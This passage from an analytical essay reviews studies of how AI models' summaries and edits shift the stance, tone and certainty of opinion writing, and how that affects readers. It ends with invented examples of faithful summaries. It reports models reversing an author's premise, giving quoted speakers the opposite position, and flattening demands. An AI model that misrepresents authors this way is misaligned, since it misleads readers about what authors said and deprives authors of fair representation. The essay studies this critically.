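The final shift of 0.057 is nearly twice the 0.03 that a single edit produces, but it depends heavily on stubbornness, the weight people give their original opinions. With stubbornness at 0.1, the population would settle at 0.642. At 0.5, it would settle at 0.527, a shift of 0.027, which is less than a single edit produces. With m at 0.9, the final shift exceeds that of a single edit only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

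This result depends on several assumptions. Everyone uses the same AI for every post, and nobody corrects its edits or discounts posts that sound machine-written. People's views move toward whatever they read, even if they disagree with it, and no news, argument or rival AI moves them back. The neutral point never changes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts. Typically, 60% of users let Gemma edit their posts, and the effect of its edits follows curves estimated from the editing experiment. On abortion, the shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. It was largest when people were easily swayed and opinion was nearly balanced, with the AI favouring the smaller side. The links between accounts are real, but the researchers chose the range of starting opinions, the levels of stubbornness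 and the share of AI users. The simulations therefore show that a small bias could grow, but they don't show that this has happened on any platform.

Summarizing an op-ed once has only the effect of a single edit. A feedback loop would form only if readers changed their minds and then wrote something that a model summarized or edited.

### Longer arguments: more neutral or more extreme?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) contains what looks like strong evidence of flattening. In the study, 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users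 would be about 51%.

The heavy users mostly let the model write for them, so this part of the study doesn't test editing. It also doesn't show that the model made their essays neutral, because Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the model, but the 27 heavy users chose to rely on it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

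The second part of the study tests editing on texts that are close to advocacy. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars in a form suitable for a local newspaper's opinion page. They revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with requests ranging from a general revision to a grammar-only correction.

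The students' own revisions changed their essays' embeddings slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions changed them far more and all in much the same direction, even when the models were asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student argued that perhaps America was not ready for the cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense.

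Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such reversals but no count, and an embedding can't show how often they happened. The expert's comments may also have encouraged changes of content, since many were about claims and evidence. But the comments can't be the only reason, because emotional wording changed even more without them. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, which fits the loss of personal voice in the browser summaries.

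The evidence on tone is mixed. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had models improve argumentative texts, including the same student essays, and compared the versions on 57 measures. They report that the models made the English texts "more negative", by which they mean less positive. For the strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1, the average score fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, a small move toward neutral. In Abdulhai and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the models used 37% to 54% more positive emotional words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, because a text can gain both kinds of words and still have a balanced score, and the studies used different models.

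Huber and Niklaus also found that the edited arguments were more persuasive in nearly every case, but language models gave those ratings. In a small blind check, two computer scientists preferred the edited version 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. An edit can improve an argument while changing its tone, so a reader's preference for the edited version doesn't show that it kept the author's meaning.

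The largest editing study suggests that AI editing moves texts away from neutrality. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, the writer's bullet points or just a number showing how much the writer agreed with the proposal. Writers could correct the AI's version but did so only 23% of the time. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

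On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry. Averaged over 20 scales, the change was 10.5 points when the model had only the number. When the model had the full paragraph and was told to keep its length, the average change fell to 4.8 points if it was asked to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6.0 if it was asked to "improve" it. Because people gave the ratings, the quirks of model judges can't explain these results.

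The tests on strength of claim and tone also suggested that summaries combine more confidence with less anger. The greater extremity is harder to reconcile with the neutral essays and the softer stances in the browser audit. The model's role may explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues' models had the writer's position to work from and had to argue for it in the first person, whereas a summarizer describes somebody else's argument. A person who asks for an essay on money and happiness might not give the model any position. An experiment could test this explanation by having one model rewrite an op-ed in the author's voice and summarize it in the third person, with both texts the same length.

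### Quotations that change sides

In news writing, the reporter tells the story, but the people quoted should keep their own views. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models sets of ten invented interview statements on political topics, some left-wing and some right-wing, and had them write 10,850 articles. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, depending on the model, the article gave the speaker a position opposite to their original one. GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels matched those of two people almost perfectly in a check of 150 articles.

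The rate is alarming, but it's a poor guide to ordinary summaries because the instructions cast the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowed it to rewrite statements to fit its own stance. The model had to keep direct quotations word for word and label paraphrases. The published rate doesn't separate quotations from paraphrases, so it's unclear how many reversals broke the rules.

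The articles also test for leakage, because the models were free to choose a side. All seven turned right-wing speakers into left-wing ones more often than the reverse, although for GPT-4o the split was only 52% to 48%. Yoo and Shin had also asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of statements, and it preferred the left-wing one 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right. A model's answers to direct questions can evidently be a poor guide to how it rewrites other people's words.

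### Weighing the causes

Of the possible causes of drift, product instructions have the strongest evidence. Removing one line from Grok's instructions nearly eliminated a bias, and adding one sentence to Gemma's could reverse another, but neither test involved summaries. A similar instruction might explain Microsoft Edge's uneven treatment of left and right, but outsiders can't edit Edge's prompt to test this.

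Drift can occur without compression. In Huber and Niklaus' tests, the models made very short arguments about 40% longer, and the English arguments among them still became less positive. Compression may still add to the drift in summaries, as it seems to have done when the browsers made articles sound more alarming. To measure its effect, researchers could have a model restate the same op-eds at full length, half length and a tenth of the length, with otherwise identical instructions, but none of these studies did so.

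A claim's position in the text may also determine whether a summary includes it. Some models' summaries of parliamentary debates represented the opening speakers best, and summaries of partisan commentary drew most on the first passage. If an op-ed opens with an anecdote and saves its demand for the last paragraph, a summary might therefore omit the demand. However, position can't explain why summaries reverse the stance of posts only one or two sentences long. An easy experiment would be to move an op-ed's demand from the end to the beginning and summarize both versions, but no known study has done this.

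Some reference summaries lose the author's stance, which is a plausible cause of drift in the older programs trained on them. ChatGPT also tended to pick up the slant of a human example in its prompt. Reference summaries are less likely to explain drift in edited posts, since polishing a post is a different task. Nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical summarizers, one on references that keep the author's stance and one on references that lose it.

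Several findings support the idea that a model's opinions leak into its edits and summaries, including the correlation of 0.41 and the difficulty of steering models away from strong default stances. A summary in Vijay and colleagues' study that added an appeal for gun control to a story about hoax calls could be another example. But the results on atheism and on GPT-4o's right-leaning articles count against a simple version of the idea, and a general preference for warm, agreeable prose would produce some of the same shifts. A better test would be to change a model's opinion on one topic through further training, without changing its style, and check whether its edits on that topic shifted.

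Kennedy and colleagues suspect that training toward neutrality causes centre-collapse. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may reward caution on political questions. Abdulhai and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues also suspect this kind of training, but they think it may reward text that sounds convincing, confident or upbeat rather than cautious.

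One of Röttger and colleagues' follow-up studies gives some support to this second account. They first told the models to preserve the writer's stance. This lowered the increase in apparent extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They then had the model draft several paragraphs and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. The increase fell to 3.4 points, but writers also preferred the AI's version to their own less often (48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%). If users like the less faithful text better, training on their preferences could make a writing assistant less faithful.

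The people who rate a summary are usually its readers, not the author of the original text, and they might prefer a calm summary to a forceful one. The same training could therefore make a model blander when it summarizes an advocate's work, even if it makes the model bolder when it writes for her. Several developers publish versions of their models from before and after this stage of training, so researchers could give the same op-eds to both versions and compare the summaries. The earlier versions follow instructions poorly and would need worked examples in the prompt, which can also slant the summaries.

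## What summaries do to their readers

A summary can soften an op-ed without changing what its readers end up thinking. Scoring the texts can't show whether readers' views change. In a few experiments, researchers gave people summaries or reworded texts and measured what they then thought, wanted or were willing to hear. Most of these experiments used product reviews, health topics or headlines, and none used summaries of op-eds.

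### Persuasion, misunderstanding and openness

Suppose Dan, who has no opinion on betting advertisements, reads the flattened summary of the op-ed about the city's buses, in which the author "raises concerns" and "wants the council to act". The summary may change his own opinion of the advertisements, which is persuasion. It may give him a false belief about the author, such as that a warning label would satisfy her. It may also affect his openness, meaning his willingness to read her op-ed or listen to people who agree with her.

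These effects can occur separately. If Dan already supports a ban, he doesn't need persuading, but the flattened summary will still mislead him about the author. If he works for a betting company, the mild wording might make him more willing to listen to her because he doesn't know what she is demanding.

An advocacy text is meant to persuade, so a faithful summary that wins a reader over serves the author's purpose. The harm from a distorted summary is the difference between its effect on readers and the effect a faithful one would have had, so a good experiment needs both kinds of summary.

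### Buying a product after a positive summary

Alessa and colleagues had counted changes of tone in language models' summaries. After a reviewer objected that they had never tested whether those changes affect people's decisions, they ran an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

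The published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 62% (84/52 ≈ 1.62).

The choice of reviews matters more. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. It also mentions that the researchers picked examples with extreme changes of tone. In their reply to the reviewer, the researchers specify that these summaries had wrongly made neutral or negative reviews positive. Such shifts were rare in their tests on Amazon reviews, occurring in about 4% of each model's summaries. Shifts from positive to neutral were more common.

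If that 4% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points. Summaries that tone down praise might cancel that increase, but the experiment didn't include any.

The chi-squared test also overstates the certainty of the result. The reported value of 78, with rates of 84% and 52%, would require roughly 660 decisions, or nine or ten from each of the 70 people. The test treats those decisions as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble one another. The effect would probably survive a stricter test, because even with one decision per person, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

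A bigger weakness is that nobody read a faithful summary. A short text may be easier to act on than a full review whatever its tone, so some of the 32 points could come from the format. Alessa and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how large a change of tone has to be before it affects a decision.

### Reading the summary before the source

A misleading summary may do less harm if people go on to read the original. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 278 Americans, who judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags as if buying them for a friend. Participants saw the product description, then an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

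The researchers started from real Amazon summaries and made positive and negative versions with the same structure. Customers "praise" the camera's picture quality in the positive version and "raise concerns" about it in the negative one. Either version could appear with positive or negative reviews, so some participants saw a summary that contradicted the reviews.

People's opinions moved toward the summary, and negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The order in which people saw them mattered most. Summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence either way.

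If the same holds for op-eds, reading the full text will at least partly correct a reader misled by a summary. But many readers won't read the full text. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links that follow.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate the influence of summaries. Their participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their judgements more. This evidence is indirect, because someone can find a summary unhelpful and still be aware that it changed her mind.

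The purchases were hypothetical, and the altered summaries reversed nearly every verdict on the product. Most studies of political texts have found much milder drift.

### One-sided summaries of public debates

In the largest of these experiments, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about a publicly debated health topic: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed the model to emphasize only benefits or only harms. The control group saw the same results without a summary.

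Participants then rated the practice on six-point scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. Compared with the control group, those who saw a benefit summary were 0.38 points more favourable and those who saw a harm summary were 0.40 points less favourable. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the benefit summary would be more favourable than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

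Nobody saw a balanced summary, so comparisons with the control group mix the effect of slant with the effect of having a summary. Comparing the two kinds of summary gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of slant, because they differ in slant but not in length or format. The gap between their readers was 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation.

The summaries only repeated information already on the page. Choosing which facts to repeat was enough to shift attitudes, which is how emphasis framing is supposed to work. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time between people with and without a summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the shift.

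The effects on intentions and policy views were less consistent. Harm summaries moved both by about a third of a point. Benefit summaries moved intentions by 0.15 points and policy views by 0.06, shifts small enough to be chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant either, so these results don't show that warnings persuade better than praise. Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic and of those who trusted AI. Someone who uses a summary to learn about an unfamiliar campaign would fall into the first group.

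Participants answered immediately after seeing the page, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also tested deliberately slanted summaries. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, ordinary summaries removed slant far more often than they added it. If persuasion shrinks in proportion to slant, which nobody has checked, two summaries with a tenth of the difference in slant that the experiment tested would leave their readers less than 0.1 points apart.

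Attribution might also weaken the effect. The sample summary about raw milk states several benefits as fact, such as that the milk "retains its full nutritional profile", whereas a summary of an op-ed can attribute each claim to the author. An experiment could show people the same summary with and without attribution, then compare how much each version persuades them and what they think the author believes.

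### Discussions that look balanced

A summary can also mislead people about what others think while making them less likely to change their own minds. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026, *Narratives and Perspectives*) ran an experiment with 144 people to test two kinds of AI summary on simulated social media discussions of political topics. One described the discussion in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

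The prose summaries made polarized discussions seem balanced and led readers to change their opinions less. The percentages drew people toward the majority view more strongly than reading the comments alone did.

An invented example shows one way that prose could create a false balance. Suppose 80 commenters support a cap on rents and 20 oppose it. A summary might say:

> Some commenters argue that the cap would protect tenants, while others fear that landlords would sell up.

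Both halves are true, but a reader could easily conclude that the commenters are evenly split. She would be wrong about them even if the summary did not change her own view of rent caps. Researchers who measured only persuasion might count the smaller change of opinion as a success.

Adding the numbers would correct the reader's mistake but might also lead her to adopt the majority view, which is a problem for anyone summarizing a public consultation. The experiment applies only partly to op-eds, because Govers and colleagues studied beliefs about a group of commenters, while the reader of an op-ed summary has to work out what one person wants.

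### Making the other side easier to hear

Some researchers think milder wording can help political opponents listen to each other. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with opinion headlines and their one-line descriptions from the left-leaning MSNBC. They chose the ten that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words in headlines with milder ones. For example, in "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". Each of 176 conservatives read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or softened version. The softer words made no detectable difference to how biased, trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to readers' willingness to consider the author's perspective.

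Another group of 100 conservatives, who saw the two versions side by side, did rate the softened ones as slightly less biased (59 versus 63 on a scale from 0 to 100). Evidently, a difference that people notice when comparing two versions can be too small to affect someone who reads only one, as readers of summaries normally do.

In the second experiment, the model could also restructure sentences to suit "a conservative communication style", so the same piece described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination". The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. The table shows how much each rewrite changed their ratings on seven-point scales. It also includes simulated readers, copies of o3-mini that the researchers told to answer as particular participants, using their age, political identity and other details.

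| Readers and version | Bias against their side | Trustworthiness | Tells the whole story | Openness to the perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, softened words | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Simulated conservatives, softened words | −0.44 | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| Conservatives, reframed | −0.38 | +0.41 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| Simulated conservatives, reframed | −0.96 | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.53 |
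| Liberals, reframed | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Simulated liberals, reframed | −0.01 | +0.13 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

Reframing made conservatives more receptive on every measure, though by less than half a point. Liberals trusted the reframed headlines slightly more and their other ratings did not change significantly, so they showed no sign of resenting the milder version of their side's argument. The figures for reframed headlines come from an analysis that combined real and simulated readers. The preregistered analysis of real readers gave slightly smaller figures for conservatives, such as 0.37 for trust.

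The rewording behind this gain may also change what the author is claiming. Changing "is a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination" turns her accusation into a report of what some unnamed people think. When 88 other conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they judged 38% of the time that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed. The figure for the softened headlines was 24%. The change from "attack" to "criticism" suggests why even single words matter, since Trump had issued an executive order, which can be called an attack but not a criticism.

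To measure openness, the study asked readers whether they would consider "the perspective in the opinion piece", so conservatives who saw a reframed headline may have become more open to a milder perspective than the author's. Feroz and Kunst tried to control for changes in meaning by adding a rating of how similar the two versions of each headline were, and the results stayed the same. But both versions share that rating, so including it could hardly alter the estimated difference between them. It would be more informative to check whether the headlines whose meaning changed most also gained the most trust, although ten headlines are too few for a firm answer.

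Microsoft Edge tends to write that an article "discusses whether" something is true when the article argues a point. This is closer to the reframing than to the word swaps, so such summaries might make opponents more willing to listen. But the experiment used headlines and covered only one left-leaning outlet, and it didn't test whether liberals would respond the same way to reframed conservative opinion.

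The simulations predicted real readers' responses poorly. Feroz and Kunst used six OpenAI models, and all six predicted that softer words would improve every rating. For the reframed headlines, the models got the direction of the effects right for conservatives but exaggerated some of them, and three predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. The models also predicted that people with a strong political identity would respond most, but people with little trust in the media did. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures, though newer models may still predict people better. A company that tested calmer summaries only on simulated readers could wrongly conclude that changing the wording was helping to bridge a political divide.

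### What readers think the author wants

No known experiment has given people a machine-written summary of an advocacy text and asked them what the author wants and how strongly. Röttger and colleagues came closest by having readers judge how extreme, confident and angry the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs seemed. But those paragraphs were in the writer's own voice, whereas readers of a summary must infer the author's view from someone else's description. In other studies, people rated how well summaries preserved an article's moral framing, but they had read the article first, which a typical reader of summaries won't have done.

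The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Each person would read an op-ed, a human-written summary that the op-ed's author had approved, or a model's summary of the same length. They would then say what the author wants, how firmly she wants it, how sure she is of her evidence and how angry she is. The author would answer the same questions about herself.

For example, suppose the betting op-ed's author rates the firmness of her demand at 95 out of 100. On average, people who read the op-ed rate it at 85, those who read the approved summary at 80, and those who read the model's summary at 60. Readers of the model's summary underestimate her firmness by 35 points, but only 20 of those points are due to the model. Readers of the op-ed itself are already 10 points too low, and even a summary she approves of loses another 5. If the model had dropped her hedges, readers could instead overestimate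 her certainty.

The experiment would need op-eds from both sides and readers who agree and disagree with each. Feroz and Kunst describe earlier research on the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see neutral coverage as biased against them. An opponent might therefore assume that the author is more radical than a flattened summary suggests, and accidentally judge her stance more accurately. Her supporters might believe the mild wording and conclude that she has moderated her position. The name of the newspaper could prompt similar guesses, so only half the participants should see it.

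## What an honest summary owes the author and the reader

Experiments can show whether a softened summary misleads readers about the author, but not whether the author or the readers have grounds for complaint. Some people think a calmer summary is better.

### The case against flattening

The argument has three premises:

1. Someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what the text says.
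2. What an advocate says includes how strongly she says it.
3. Readers take the strength of the summary for the strength of the author, unless something tells them not to.

If all three are true, a softened summary misleads readers who asked what the author says. She has to answer for a position she never took, and may lose supporters who think she has backed down.

A model that consistently softens the texts it summarizes is arguably making a mistake rather than lying, like an interpreter who mishears a threat as a complaint. A company that knows the model does this and still labels the output a summary is harder to excuse.

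The premise about strength is easiest to defend for demands. Suppose two residents write to a newspaper about a dangerous crossing. Ada demands traffic lights by September and the dismissal of the official who refused them. Ben would like the council to review the crossing when it has time. They are on the same side and may cite the same accidents, but a councillor would have to do quite different things to satisfy each of them.

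The premise is harder to defend for angry words, because their strength depends on who is writing. A columnist who calls something a "disgrace" every week may mean only that she disapproves of it, and quoting the word could make her sound angrier than her regular readers take her to be. A summarizer should therefore choose words typical of the whole piece, which may not include its most quotable insult. But replacing every strong word with "concern" would hide the difference between this columnist and someone writing to a newspaper for the first time.

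### Is a detached voice misleading?

Meeting minutes record that Mrs Okafor objected, whether she murmured or shouted, and readers don't conclude that she was calm. If people read summaries the same way, they won't judge how forceful the author was by how forceful the summary is, so a softened summary won't mislead them.

Readers who know that convention can allow for softened wording, but they can't recover what the objection was. Flattened summaries of Ada's letter and Ben's could both read "The author raises concerns about the crossing and wants the council to act," and a reader couldn't tell which letter was being summarized. Minutes that recorded a call for someone's dismissal as "concerns" would be wrong, and Mrs Okafor could ask for a correction at the next meeting. Most op-ed writers never see the summary, so they can't ask for a correction.

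Readers also couldn't correct for understatement unless summaries understated every side equally. Microsoft Edge softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, so a reader who assumed every summary was equally understated would still misjudge one side more than the other.

### Readers who want facts without heat

Many people ask for a summary because they want the information in an article, not its author's feelings. A resident who has to vote on the crossing may want to know how many accidents there were and what the lights would cost. She is asking more about the crossing than about Ada, so the first premise is at best half true of her.

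The reader's wish for a less heated summary is reasonable, but it justifies less softening than it seems to. She would gladly lose only the insults, not Ada's deadline or any hedges in the letter. Laboratory tests suggest that summaries may cool an author's tone while making her factual claims sound broader or more certain, which is the opposite of what this reader needs.

When a summarizer doesn't know whether the reader cares about the author's anger, including it is a less harmful mistake than leaving it out. An uninterested reader can skip the five words "she calls the refusal shameful", but a reader who does care can't recover the anger from a summary that omits it, and has no reason to suspect that it's missing.

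### Would calmer summaries help public debate?

Someone could accept that flattened summaries misrepresent authors and still think the summaries are worth having. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* describes reductions in political bias and anger as changes in the "desirable direction" and relates them to concerns about polarization and news avoidance. If a summary presents a furious op-ed as a reasonable concern, perhaps an opponent will listen to it.

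Reducing slant and anger may be a fair goal for summaries of news reports. Defending the same goal for op-eds requires evidence that softening helps, and there is little. Milder wording did not make conservatives more open to liberal headlines. Heavier rewriting did, but it also changed some of the claims. Any goodwill gained this way may not last. If an opponent agrees to meet Ada because he thinks a review would satisfy her, he will learn at the meeting that it would not.

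The writer's anger is also useful information for the reader. If summaries describe forty furious letters as expressions of concern, a council that relies on those summaries will be badly prepared for its next public meeting.

A browser company that decides how much anger millions of people should see in summaries, without telling them or the authors, has a newspaper editor's power but isn't publicly named as the editor. It could instead offer a button for a "calm version", which would serve readers who want less anger without misleading anyone.

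### How far attribution settles the dispute

In a summary of a single op-ed, attributing opinions to the author removes most of the conflict between keeping a neutral voice and being faithful to the text. For example, "The author calls the refusal shameful" conveys her anger in a calm tone.

Attributing a text's anger to its author does less for people who want less anger in circulation. The summary still passes the anger on, and a reader may remember an accusation long after forgetting who made it.

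Attribution also takes up space. In a 100-word summary, attributing six claims at five words each would take nearly a third of the total. One opening phrase, such as "In an op-ed, the author argues that", can cover several sentences as long as nothing from another source comes between them. A summary of a dispute needs to attribute both sides' claims. If Ada "claims" that the crossing is dangerous but the council's reply appears as plain fact, the uneven attribution tilts the summary toward the council.

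### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that its products don't yet fully follow it. In the October 2025 version, a rule about sensitive material allows models to translate, paraphrase or summarize text that a user supplies, even if they would not be allowed to write the same content from scratch. The rule doesn't set a standard for how faithful the summary should be.

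A more useful rule is that an assistant asked to "transform" a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, "should not change any aspects of the text" that nobody asked it to change. The rule's examples don't include summaries, but the rule on sensitive material lists summarizing as a transformation. Together, the two rules imply that a model asked to shorten an op-ed may cut material but should not soften the op-ed's stance.

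OpenAI illustrates the rule with code that may contain a bug. If a developer asks the model to add type labels and return only the code, the model leaves the possible bug alone. In a chat, it does the same but adds a note below the code to warn the user. The same approach would suit a summary of an op-ed that contains a factual mistake.

OpenAI says its assistant should generally give context on contested moral questions "without taking a stance". Where objectivity is appropriate, the assistant should avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Under that exception, it can write "the author calls the refusal shameful". OpenAI also expects models to write one-sided arguments on request, such as a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. It would be odd if a model could make that argument at full strength but had to weaken someone else's when summarizing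 it.

The rule "don't volunteer your own opinion" doesn't imply "don't let strong opinions show", though the two are easy to confuse. A court interpreter must translate an insult as an insult, because toning it down would help one of the parties and she must not take sides. Likewise, a model can report that an author wants an official dismissed without expressing an opinion of its own.

OpenAI's honesty rules don't clearly cover summaries that soften an author's stance out of habit. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission when that information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It also forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis. Habitual softening is probably neither deliberate nor the pursuit of an agenda, so a model could flatten every op-ed it summarized without clearly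 breaking either rule.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default of objectivity, and their users may not know it. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI can add instructions called system messages to a conversation, and users may not see them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a promise never to use these messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity". An instruction to keep every summary calm might not break that promise, because whoever wrote it would probably think it made the summaries more objective.

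OpenAI has since revised its rules. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but the list of changes doesn't mention summaries. The notes also describe a February 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant's answers "more measured and grounded in tone". That tone may well suit advice, but it would do harm if a model applied it to a summary of a furious letter. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 Instant did so.

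Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on the subject. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. The distinction between a model's opinions and an author's also applies to Claude, so Anthropic's aim of preventing political bias is no reason for Claude to mute a text that someone asks it to summarize.

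### Even-handedness is not faithfulness

Both companies test their models for political bias, but it's unclear whether either one tests summaries. A perfect score for even-handedness still wouldn't show that a model reports an author's views faithfully.

Suppose one op-ed scores 0.9 on the scale from against to for, and another scores 0.1. Model A's summaries score 0.6 and 0.4, so it treats the two sides identically, moving each by 0.3. Model B's summaries score 0.9 and 0.2, which preserves the supporter's stance and slightly softens the opponent's. Model A would do better on a test of even-handedness, although model B stays closer to both authors' positions, especially the supporter's.

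A test for summaries would therefore need to report two results. One is the average distance between summary and source, which is 0.3 for model A and 0.05 for model B. The other is the difference between the two sides, which is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. A company that published only the second could improve its score by flattening both sides equally.

Figures on how people use Claude suggest that such a test would be worth running. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including people following the news and learning about candidates. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. They more often asked things like where a candidate stands on an issue. A model that never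 reveals a preference could still mislead these users by misreporting candidates' positions.

### Five cases

The texts in these cases are invented. The first is an angry op-ed by a tenant:

> The directors of Larch Homes are cowards. They knew about the mould in Fenner Court for two winters, and all they sent us was a leaflet about opening windows. They should resign tonight.

An honest summary might run:

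> A tenant demands that the directors of Larch Homes resign at once. She says they knew about mould in Fenner Court for two winters and sent only a leaflet about opening windows, and she calls them "cowards".

The summary has to keep the tenant's demand, its urgency, and a sample of her anger. If she had used ten insults, one or two would be enough. The statement that the directors knew about the mould needs attribution most, because it is a factual accusation that could be wrong. The summary doesn't need a comment, since readers can see that this is one tenant's view. A sentence about how hard old buildings are to maintain would add a counterargument from the model.

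A policy brief is more likely to lose its doubts than its anger:

> A pilot in two towns suggests that free bus travel may raise school attendance by one to three percentage points, although we found no clear effect in the smaller town. We recommend a larger trial, but not a national scheme at this stage.

A careless summary would report that free buses improve attendance and that the researchers want more of them. A better one keeps the recommendation at its actual size:

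> The authors recommend a larger trial of free bus travel, but not yet a national scheme. Their pilot in two towns suggests that free travel may raise school attendance by one to three percentage points, with no clear effect in the smaller town.

Even "advise against a national scheme" would be wrong, because declining to recommend something isn't the same as opposing it. The summary attributes the finding to the pilot and the recommendation to the authors. A marked comment would be useful if something important had happened since, such as the publication of the larger trial. Prompts for such briefs should explicitly ask for the hedges, since general requests for accuracy have sometimes made claims broader.

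Next, a local party's manifesto makes a false claim:

> Crime in Port Ellery has doubled since the night shelter opened. We will close it by Christmas.

Suppose police figures show that crime fell by 4%. A cautious model might drop the claim or write that the party "is worried about crime". Here flattening would do the party a favour, because it would hide the worst flaw in the argument. Correcting the figure within the summary would create a different problem, since readers might think the party had admitted the fall. The summary should keep the claim, attribute it and put the correction outside:

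> The party promises to close the night shelter by Christmas. It says that crime has doubled since the shelter opened.
>
> *Comment, not from the manifesto: police figures show that recorded crime fell by 4% over this period.*

A summarizer's comment on a text should address a claim that matters to the argument and cite evidence. The summarizer also has to apply the same threshold for commenting to every party. A model that corrects one party's errors but ignores similar errors by its rival biases the comparison, even if every correction is true. If the product has no room for comments, the summary has to rely on attribution alone to show whose claims it is reporting.

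Manifestos that promote violence need stricter treatment. OpenAI prohibits its models from praising or aiding violent extremism, and in its examples, extremist propaganda must appear with a clear label and critical context.

The fourth text is a user's own draft of a letter:

> I think the library should probably stay open on Sundays. Closing it would be an insult to every family on this estate.

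She asks the model to summarize it. Since she is both author and reader, the summary can't mislead her about what she thinks, but it can mislead her about what she has written. If the model tells her that she "argues firmly" for Sunday opening, she may send the letter without noticing the "probably". A more useful answer would be:

> Your draft says that the library should probably stay open on Sundays, and it calls closing it an insult to every family on the estate.
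>
> *Comment: the first sentence sounds much less sure than the second. Is that what you want?*

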